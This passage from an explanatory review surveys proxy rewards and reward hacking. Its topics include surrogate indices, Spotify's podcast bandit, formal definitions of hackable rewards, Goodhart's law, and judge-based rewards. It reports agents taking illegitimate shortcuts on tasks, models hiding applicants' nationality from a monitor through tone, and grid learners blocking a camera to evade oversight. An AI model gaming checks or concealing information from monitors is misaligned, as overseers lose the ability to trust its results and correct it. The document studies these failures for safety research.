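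In the HIV simulator, a simple baseline that assumed the latest reward would continue had the smallest error of any method after 50 of the 200 steps, because most patients were stable by then.

### Learning before the outcome arrives

The methods so far predict the long-term outcome once, at the end of a test. A learner can also update its prediction every day. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this for new podcasts on Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. If the system waited for complete results, it could not learn anything about a show for its first two months.

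1. The designers use earlier shows to estimate the typical pattern of listening over 60 days, how much shows differ, and how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on the others.
2. For each new show, the algorithm starts with a belief based on these estimates. The belief covers the show's average listening on each of the 60 days and how uncertain each average is.
3. For each user, the algorithm draws one plausible 60-day pattern per show from its current beliefs, adds up the days and recommends the show with the highest total. This is Thompson sampling applied to whole listening patterns.
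4. The next day, it receives one more day of listening records for everyone who got an earlier recommendation. Since the days are correlated, it updates its belief about all 60 days, including those that no listener has reached yet.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4. From day 60 onwards, complete results come in for the earliest users.

The update in step 4 works like this in a simplified case. Suppose shows average 10 days of listening out of 60, with a standard deviation of 4 between shows. In the first week they average 2 days, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between the two figures is 0.9. A new show averages 3 days in its first week among thousands of listeners. The expected total rises to

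10 + 0.9 × (4/0.5) × (3 − 2) = 17.2 days

and the standard deviation of the belief falls from 4 to 4 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.7. The algorithm can already favour this show, seven weeks before the first complete result.

Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses by not always recommending the best show. Early feedback multiplies the main part of the bound by e^(−I), where I is a measure of how much information the partial records contain about a show's average reward. In their model, this factor equals the standard deviation with early feedback divided by the standard deviation without it, which is about 0.44 in the example. If the early days contain no information about the average reward, I is zero and the bound is the same as for a learner that waits.

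In simulations using real listening records from 200 shows, the algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical learner that saw all 60 days of results immediately. A learner that waited for complete results made no progress for 60 days, and one that used only whether people came back on the second day kept losing reward throughout. When one show left the catalogue and a new one joined every day, the algorithm lost less than half as much reward as either of these two learners.

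These gains depended on the estimates from earlier shows. With an uninformative starting belief, the algorithm did about as badly as the learner that waited. It therefore relies on new shows resembling old ones in how early listening relates to later listening.

Spotify then ran a two-month test on a shelf of recommended podcasts, involving hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group got the earlier system of Maystre and colleagues, which ranks shows by the chance that a user tries them multiplied by the expected days of listening afterwards. The new version changed only how the system estimated those days.

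| Change per recommendation seen | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users who tried the show | almost +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The large gains for recent shows are partly due to a weak baseline, because the earlier system gave every show with less than 60 days of data the same default estimate. The live version always ranked shows by expected value and never deliberately explored. The test therefore supports using partial records but not the Thompson sampling in step 3.

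### From single changes to a learner that keeps optimising

Most of the evidence that short-term measures work comes from tests of one change at a time. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly leave out the combined effect of many changes. There are several reasons to doubt that this evidence applies to a learner that makes many changes, adjusting its policy every day to raise an index.

Small harms can add up unnoticed. Suppose the app introduces its sensational titles in twenty small steps, each adding 0.1 clicks but losing 0.075 visits through reduced trust. The index predicts a gain of 0.05 visits per step, but the net effect is a loss of 0.025, which is probably too small for an ordinary test to detect. After twenty steps, users make half a visit less, the same loss as from the single large change. The Netflix study found no harmful launches, but that doesn't rule out this kind of gradual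 loss, because the study covers only harms large enough to be statistically significant within 63 days.

Unlike a product team, a learner also picks whichever change scores highest on the index, which favours actions that the index overrates. Reversals may be rare among the changes that engineers propose, but they are most common with changes to content quality, and a recommender changes the quality of what people see every time it adjusts its ranking.

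Optimising the index can change how well it predicts the long-term outcome. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts later activity in the same way. A learner that controls notifications could learn to do this without anyone intending it. The relationship can also drift without such interventions. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of a shift between their two experiments, which were less than a year apart. Partly for this reason, they learned the final policy from the second experiment alone.

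Spotify's system is the best evidence on the other side. It regularly updates its estimates, acts on them, and improved the 60-day outcome in a large test. But it relies on predictions only until the real outcome is known. If a show's early listeners stop listening, the complete records will show this within two months, and the estimate will fall. A system that optimises predicted satisfaction five years ahead cannot be corrected this way unless someone eventually measures satisfaction. The 60-day improvement, like Spotify's earlier 81% gain, was also in listening and not necessarily in satisfaction.

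Designers can recreate some of this correction. In their second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept part of the assignment random, so that each round of decisions also produced new experimental data for the next. The workshop participants agreed that validating an index requires at least some long experiments. For a continuous learner, this could mean keeping a random group of users on the old policy for a year or more. The comparison would measure the combined effect of every policy the learner used during that period. Designers could learn from it that the index had failed, but not which of the learner's adjustments had caused the harm.

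## What happens when a proxy reward is optimised hard

A surrogate index that predicts well for the changes engineers usually make can predict badly for the changes a learner picks, and other proxy rewards have the same weakness. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic flow among many human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards average speed, which is reasonable because journeys in ordinary traffic tend to be shorter when speeds are higher.

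Suppose one of the cars learns to stop on a slip road, so that nobody behind it can join the motorway. If the motorway carries far more cars than the slip road, average speed rises, but the drivers in the queue may never arrive. Human drivers almost never do this, so it barely affects the relationship between speed and journey time in ordinary traffic, but a learner that maximises average speed may do it all the time.

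### Proxies that are safe under every change of policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. A plan that scores higher under this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so the owner is no worse off even if the plan leaves out the kitchen.

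The second proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 under this proxy and 1 under the true reward. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, it earns 0.5 on average under both. Switching from the first plan to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues considered all policies, including random ones, in environments with finitely many states and actions. They proved that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is linear in the state distribution. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and a learner that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make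 that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't make the pair unhackable, because these policies still leave room for small changes in every direction.

With a finite list of policies, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. To find one, the designer can gradually change the true reward towards one that would reverse the order of two policies. Two policies must have equal returns before they swap places, so the designer can stop at the first tie, before any order is reversed. The designer usually has little choice of such proxies. In an example with two states and two actions, the designer can make only one pair of the four deterministic policies equal without making all four equal.

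Almost every proxy in use is hackable by this definition, including those that work well. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", since it also counts policies that no learner would find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy has. The negative of the true reward is therefore not a proxy, and a mediocre policy that beats the base policy is not reward hacking.

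Some invented scores for the traffic example show how little a high correlation guarantees:

| Traffic | Share of time under base policy | Speed score (proxy) | Journey score (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Jammed | 49.5% | −1 | −1 |
| Slip road blocked | 1% | 2 | −5 |

The correlation here is 0.79. It would be 0.98 if drivers blocked the slip road only 0.1% of the time, but a learner that always blocked it would do just as much damage.

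To limit the damage, the designer also has to limit how far the new policy's state distribution d moves from the base policy's distribution d₀. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ d²/d₀ − 1

The chi-squared divergence is zero if the two policies' state distributions are the same, and large if the new policy spends much of its time in states that are rare under the base policy. If the base policy blocks the road 1% of the time and the new policy always blocks it, the divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

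Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved a bound that combines the two quantities. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let p be its average under the new policy. If the true reward has standard deviation σ under the base policy, the true return changes by at least

σ[ρp − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − p²)]

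The true reward is the sum of a part proportional to the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes ρp to the return. The designer doesn't know the second part, but it can lower the return only as far as the state distribution has changed in ways the proxy doesn't reflect. The quantity χ² − p² measures this change.

| Policy | Time flowing, jammed, blocked | Proxy | True reward | Change guaranteed by the bound | Actual change |
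|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0.02 | −0.05 | – | – |
| Fewer jams | 69.5%, 29.5%, 1% | 0.42 | 0.35 | at least +0.29 | +0.40 |
| Always block | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2 | −5 | at least −4.95 | −4.95 |

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a similar bound, and they train the learner on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Chatbot developers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's and the base policy's action probabilities instead. This penalty can stay small even when a single unusual action leads to a state the base policy never reaches. KL divergence also grows more slowly than χ², so even if it compared state distributions, it would be only about 4.6 for a policy that always blocks the road.

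They tested the idea in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in chatbot training. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty gave a worse true return than the base policy. Penalising changes in the state distribution prevented this and improved on the base policy. However, the method can't safely discover behaviour very different from the base policy's, and choosing the right penalty requires an estimate of the correlation ρ, which nobody has the data to make when the goal is satisfaction in five years.

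### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues train the policy to perform as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This worst case has an exact formula, so the learner in effect maximises the bound given above. A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This rules out implausible worst cases and lets the designer see which weights would do the most harm.

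In five test environments, the new methods had true rewards similar to those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method and better worst-case scores, which is unsurprising because they train for those scores. A broader test used 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each level of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The first version had the highest average reward and the lowest variation over a wide range of correlation levels.

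Part of the earlier method's weakness came from undertraining the neural network that estimates how far the state distribution has moved. The network failed to detect some states that the base policy never visits, and training it for longer reduced visits to those states. The worst-case scores exclude runs that reach such states, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, and the time spent there is reported separately.

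The designer must still choose ρ, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ, and their guarantee applies only if the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

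### The geometry of a falling true reward

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In reinforcement learning, the true reward often rises at first and then falls as a policy is optimised for a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern using the angle between the two rewards. The correlation between two rewards is also the cosine of an angle, but one that weights each state by how often the base policy visits it. The paper's angle does not use these weights.

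A small version of the podcast app needs only two dimensions. Each day the app shows a sensational, history or news programme:

| Programme | Clicks (proxy) | Satisfaction (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 3 | 1 |
| History | 2 | 3 |
| News | 0 | 0 |

An equilateral triangle with a flat top edge can represent every mix of programmes. The top left corner stands for always showing sensational programmes, the top right for always showing history and the bottom for always showing news. Every other point is a mixture, with equal shares at the centre. Since clicks and satisfaction are linear in these shares, each rises fastest in the same direction everywhere. Clicks rise fastest at 19° to the left of straight up and satisfaction at 41° to the right, so the angle between the two directions is 60°.

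Training starts at the centre and moves in the direction of clicks. Satisfaction rises too, because the angle between the clicks and satisfaction directions is less than 90°. At the top edge, the app no longer shows any news, so training can't move any higher. Moving left along the edge replaces history with sensational programmes, which still increases clicks but lowers satisfaction.

| Point on the path | Clicks | Satisfaction |
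|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Top edge (60% sensational, 40% history) | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Top left corner | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Satisfaction now falls because the limit on what policies can do forces the path to turn, even though the proxy and the true reward haven't changed. If satisfaction rose fastest slightly to the left of vertical instead, it would keep rising along the edge.

Larger problems have many dimensions and boundaries, and the path can turn at each boundary. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the path always follows the steepest increase in the proxy, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. Later segments therefore point further away from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely. The researchers expect ordinary training algorithms to follow roughly this kind of path.

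### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The same geometry gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the next segment makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true reward's direction. The true reward can fall only if this exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

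proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × the most that could be gained per unit of distance

In the podcast example, clicks increase at the maximum rate along the first segment, but at only 33% of that rate along the edge. This is below sin 60°, which is about 0.87, so the rule stops training at the top edge, where satisfaction is 1.80. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15° would have continued to the corner, because sin 15° is about 0.26.

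Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small environments and rewards, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. In 19.3% of them, the true reward eventually fell as the proxy was optimised harder. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward, so this figure doesn't show how often such falls happen with rewards that people write. The falls were less severe for short-sighted learners.

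The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in randomly generated environments to 44% in grids with a cliff. The loss is this large because the rule stops if any reward within the angle θ could fall, even when the true reward would keep rising. If users were satisfied exactly in proportion to their clicks, the podcast app would still stop at 2.60 instead of reaching 3.00. The rule can also stop only at policies on the training path, so it never reaches the history corner, where satisfaction is 3.

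### When would optimisation be catastrophic?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable learner needs limits of this kind, because designers can't supply enough information to make a fixed proxy safe. They call a result catastrophic if its true value is below a threshold V†. This threshold is at most the value of the best policy that can be chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and stays there.

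Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ ε)

Here ε is the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities V† and ε, and it grows as ε shrinks. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable learner could bring it about, and the attainability p is the largest of these chances. The factor 1/p arises because the proxy has to include fallbacks for when a good outcome isn't possible. If each good outcome is possible only one time in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million of them.

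The minimum number of bits depends heavily on V†, ε and p. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p of one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large minimum because they treat an outcome as the whole history of what the system observes, and so suppose that a single safe outcome takes terabytes to specify. In the formula, this requires ε to be one divided by a number with trillions of digits.

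The theorem also depends on several premises, including that the designer fixes the proxy before the learner finds out about its environment. In practice, developers often correct a reward after a failure. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a possible remedy, but it helps only if someone notices the failure in time.

The reward must also depend only on outcomes. Most learned rewards meet this condition, since an outcome can include everything the system observes. The condition excludes training a system to imitate people's actions.

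Another premise is that the learner knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. No current system does this. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether frozen systems can be dangerous in the same way. The premise becomes more realistic as systems improve, but the theorem doesn't establish how capable a system must be before the danger begins.

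The least realistic premise is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known groups, where every outcome in a group has the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/p would still be huge, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group instead contained ten million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, at least one would almost certainly be attainable, and 1/p would fall from a million to about 1. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes.

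The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is unrelated to what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people have arranged much of the world to make what they value attainable.

Finally, optimising an arbitrary reward must be much worse than doing nothing useful. This is plausible for a powerful system that runs an electricity grid, but less so for an app that can only choose which banners to show.

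The theorem is therefore a warning about very capable learners with fixed objectives and wide powers, and it doesn't predict how current systems will behave. Marklund and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information is enough for some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, to do better than the uninformed policy, although their proof doesn't specify that limit.

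### Reward hacking rates in language-model agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models took illegitimate shortcuts when working as agents with tools. The tasks involved processing data, analysing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. Every task had an honest solution, and the instructions didn't mention monitoring. A program outside the agent's workspace checked the results, and fixed rules were used to search the activity logs for shortcuts. Each task also had a harder version that took more work to solve honestly but added no opportunities to cheat.

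| Model | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
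| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The benchmark counts any run in which the agent took a shortcut, even if its answer was correct. Its rates therefore measure a tendency to cheat rather than the resulting loss, so they don't measure reward hacking as Skalse or Laidlaw and their colleagues define it.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate of reward hacking was more than 20 times V3's. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with reward hacking, but not as proof that it caused the difference.

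Agents generally took more shortcuts on longer chains of tasks. Rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off or fell slightly. The fifth step is also the first one that the agent can't check for itself, which Thaman thinks makes shortcuts more attractive, so length may not be the main reason for the jump. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the pattern across models is more reliable than any single model's curve.

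Thaman made the environment harder to exploit by restricting access to files, protecting the grading system, checking individual steps and randomising intermediate results. These changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could usually complete the tasks without exploits.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but reported that they cheat in more sophisticated ways. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set of software tasks. Rogero concludes that secure environments reduce cheating, but that developers usually can't block every route, especially when capable agents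 look for another route after one is blocked.

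## Judgements used as rewards when the outcome cannot be observed

Securing the test environment reduces cheating only if a program can check the result. When a chatbot gives career advice or an agent plans a research project, nobody knows the outcome during training, so the reward has to come from a person or a model that judges the behaviour itself.

Designers can show the judge a single action, a whole run, or a simulation of what happened afterwards. Each choice leads to different errors.

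### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method in which the overseer does the looking ahead and the learner does none. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

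r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In Farquhar and colleagues' method, the approval is the overseer's forecast of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what the action led to. Earlier actions get no credit for later rewards, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Regret-based preferences also allow one-step training, but Farquhar and colleagues use one-step training for safety, to prevent reward hacks that need at least two steps and in which no step would earn the extra reward alone.

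In one of their experiments, a language model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program that has to pass them. Another model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for passing them. Suppose the program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set:

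| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary return for the first step | MONA's reward for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards easy tests. Under MONA, easy and thorough tests earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model towards easier tests. It doesn't push the model towards more thorough ones either, because this overseer ignores coverage.

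Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA learner has no incentive to influence any state or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

### Easy tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods in each. In the programming task, they trained ten models with each method. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. They had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

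The next task was to approve or reject loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so a model that could pass on the nationality would get more reward.

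Models with ordinary training learned to do this through the tone of the summary. They wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but for an English teacher with the same figures they emphasised how little money was left. Penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these models did much worse, which shows that their decisions depended on nationality. The change did not affect MONA models, which scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

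The models probably avoided mentioning nationality before training began, rather than learning from the monitor to hide it. When the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentioning nationality, the models still conveyed it through tone.

The last environment was a small grid with two blocks and a hole. A learner earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a block in the hole, but a learner can push in both if it first uses one to obstruct the camera's view. Learners that looked many steps ahead did this. A MONA learner pushed in one block, as intended, when its approval came from the value function of a well-behaved policy. When the approval was noisy, the learner had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for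 the learner to complete the task but too short for it to discover how to evade the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried various ways of colluding but settled on honest bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so the game gave no evidence about whether MONA prevents collusion.

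### The limit set by the overseer's foresight

A MONA system can't learn to value a plan whose benefits its overseer doesn't foresee. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Developers who use MONA give up strategies like this to avoid harmful ones that people understand equally badly.

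The system can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the exact value of the next state with the overseer taking over from there, choosing the action with the highest total of reward and approval is one round of the policy improvement described earlier. The resulting policy is therefore at least as good as the overseer's. If the approval comes from V∗ instead, the result is optimal. People often recognise good moves that they wouldn't have found themselves, and MONA can use that ability.

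The protection works only if real consequences don't affect the approval. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish each case and used its result as the approval for the summary. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and so raise the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why.

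MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advised designers to use steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

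### Dividing a verdict among the steps of a run

Judging every step separately is expensive when a task takes dozens of them. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, have a model judge each finished run once and then spread its verdict over the steps. They build on GRPO, a common algorithm that makes several attempts at each task and measures how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. GRPO applies this score, A, equally to every token in the attempt, so a useless step in a good attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the task. DRACO changes both the reward and the way it is shared out:

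1. A judge model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, based on the task and on six attempts at it.
2. The judge marks each attempt as pass, fail or not applicable on every criterion, and names the steps responsible. The algorithm discards criteria that no attempt failed.
3. The attempt's reward is (passes − fails)/(passes + fails). Comparing it with the rest of the group gives A.
4. The quality Q of a step is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality.
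5. The weight w of a step is Q if A is positive and 1 − Q if A is negative. Every token in the step then receives

A · N · w/(n · W)

where n is the number of tokens in the step, N is the number in all steps, and W is the sum of the weights.

Suppose an agent has to pay a friend back for dinner, and its attempt has three steps:

| Step | Tokens | Criteria passed | Credit per token if A = 0.6 | Credit per token if A = −0.6 |
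|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right contact | 100 | 2 of 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Works out the amount | 300 | 1 of 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Sends the payment twice | 100 | 0 of 1 | 0 | −2.00 |

Finding the contact gets most of the credit when the attempt is better than average, and the double payment gets most of the blame when it is worse. The total is 300 or −300, the same as if each of the 500 tokens had received 0.6 or −0.6. Dividing by n prevents a step from gaining influence just because it is long.

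Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Programs can check whether an agent has completed an AppWorld task, but DRACO used these checks only for the final evaluation. They also tested the models on customer service for a bank, which was not part of the training.

| Training | AppWorld, standard tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | Banking |
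|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Real outcome as reward | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| New rubric for each task | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| New rubric with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

DRACO gained 15.9 percentage points on the standard tasks, but training on random rewards also raised the score, to 74.0%. The rubrics and step credit therefore account for about 11 of those points. Much of the improvement was in reliability. The share of standard tasks that the model solved in all three tries rose by 25.2 points, while the share it solved at least once rose by only 3.9 points.

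A fixed rubric soon stops being informative. The model passed well over 90% of its criteria within about 25 training steps, after which good and bad attempts received nearly the same reward. Criteria written for each task, with the easy ones removed, continued to distinguish between attempts. They also let the judge link a specific failure to a particular step, which may be why assigning credit to individual steps helped more with new rubrics.

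The comparison with real outcomes is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline was plain GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward for the whole attempt. On an older model with 32 billion parameters, SALT, which combines real outcomes with step credit, reached 66.2% on the standard tasks, against 62.9% for DRACO. Gandhi and colleagues also didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. They acknowledge that better results don't establish that the credit went to the right steps.

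DRACO lacks MONA's protection against hacks that take several steps. Its judge receives the whole run, including how the apps responded, and a favourable verdict also rewards the early steps. An agent could therefore learn to prepare a deception in one step and carry it out in another.

### Scoring each step against written criteria

Comparing attempts within a group teaches the learner nothing if they all fail, because each attempt's reward then equals the group average. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small language model failed 96.5% of its attempts at long tasks early in training, and 85.6% of the groups had no successes. But 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts contained a useful signal, such as a valid operation or some progress.

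TRCA scores individual steps using criteria that a language model writes for each type of task before training. During training, the algorithm checks every step against these criteria without calling a judge model. A step earns credit if it finds relevant information or completes part of the task, and loses credit if the action is invalid. The agent still gets the usual reward for success at the end.

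TRCA gives most of the step reward (80%) only the first time an attempt meets a criterion, so the agent can't get more of it by repeating the same steps. It can give the other 20% repeatedly. Removing this repeatable part reduced success on household tasks from 92.0% to 88.3%. Unlike potential-based shaping, TRCA lets the agent keep its bonuses at the end, so in principle they could change which policy is best.

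The table gives success rates for two model sizes on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on purchases in a simulated online shop. GiGPO and GraphGPO are earlier methods that also give credit to individual steps.

| Method | Household, 1.5 billion parameters | Shopping, 1.5 billion | Household, 7 billion | Shopping, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
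| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

The gains over GRPO are large. The gains over GraphGPO are about three points on shopping tasks, but no larger than the variation between runs on household tasks. Since TRCA keeps the final reward, these results apply to outcomes that are observable but rare. They don't show that step criteria would be enough if the outcome were never observed.

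### How reliable the judges are

A judge that makes random mistakes mostly adds noise to training, but a learner can exploit a judge that makes the same mistake every time. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-5.4, with the model being trained, the new judge was consistently more lenient. In a test with a single call per attempt, the two judges agreed on 89.4% of verdicts, but the model passed 30.4% of the criteria GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. The researchers reduced this leniency by counting a criterion as passed only if the model passed it three times out of three. The model trained with this stricter judge scored 81.1% on the standard AppWorld tasks, and judging cost $316 instead of $1,607.

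Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested judges directly with a benchmark called Plan-RewardBench. It contains 1,171 pairs of agent runs. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task, and the judge has to pick the better one. The correct answers were based mostly on the output of three language models. Two people checked a sample of 291 pairs, with substantial agreement between them.

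The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy across the benchmark's seven categories, compared with 50% for random guessing. No judge did well in every category. GPT-5, for example, chose correctly in 84.8% of the pairs about refusing harmful requests but in only 45.8% of those about difficult plans that developed over several turns.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It declined most steeply for judges that compare two runs, probably because they have to read both at once, and more gradually for models that score each run separately. The longest single run has fewer than 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter, so the figures for the longest inputs are probably based on few pairs. Newer models may also do better than the ones in the study. Even so, these judges were least reliable on long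 tasks, where a designer most needs a judge.

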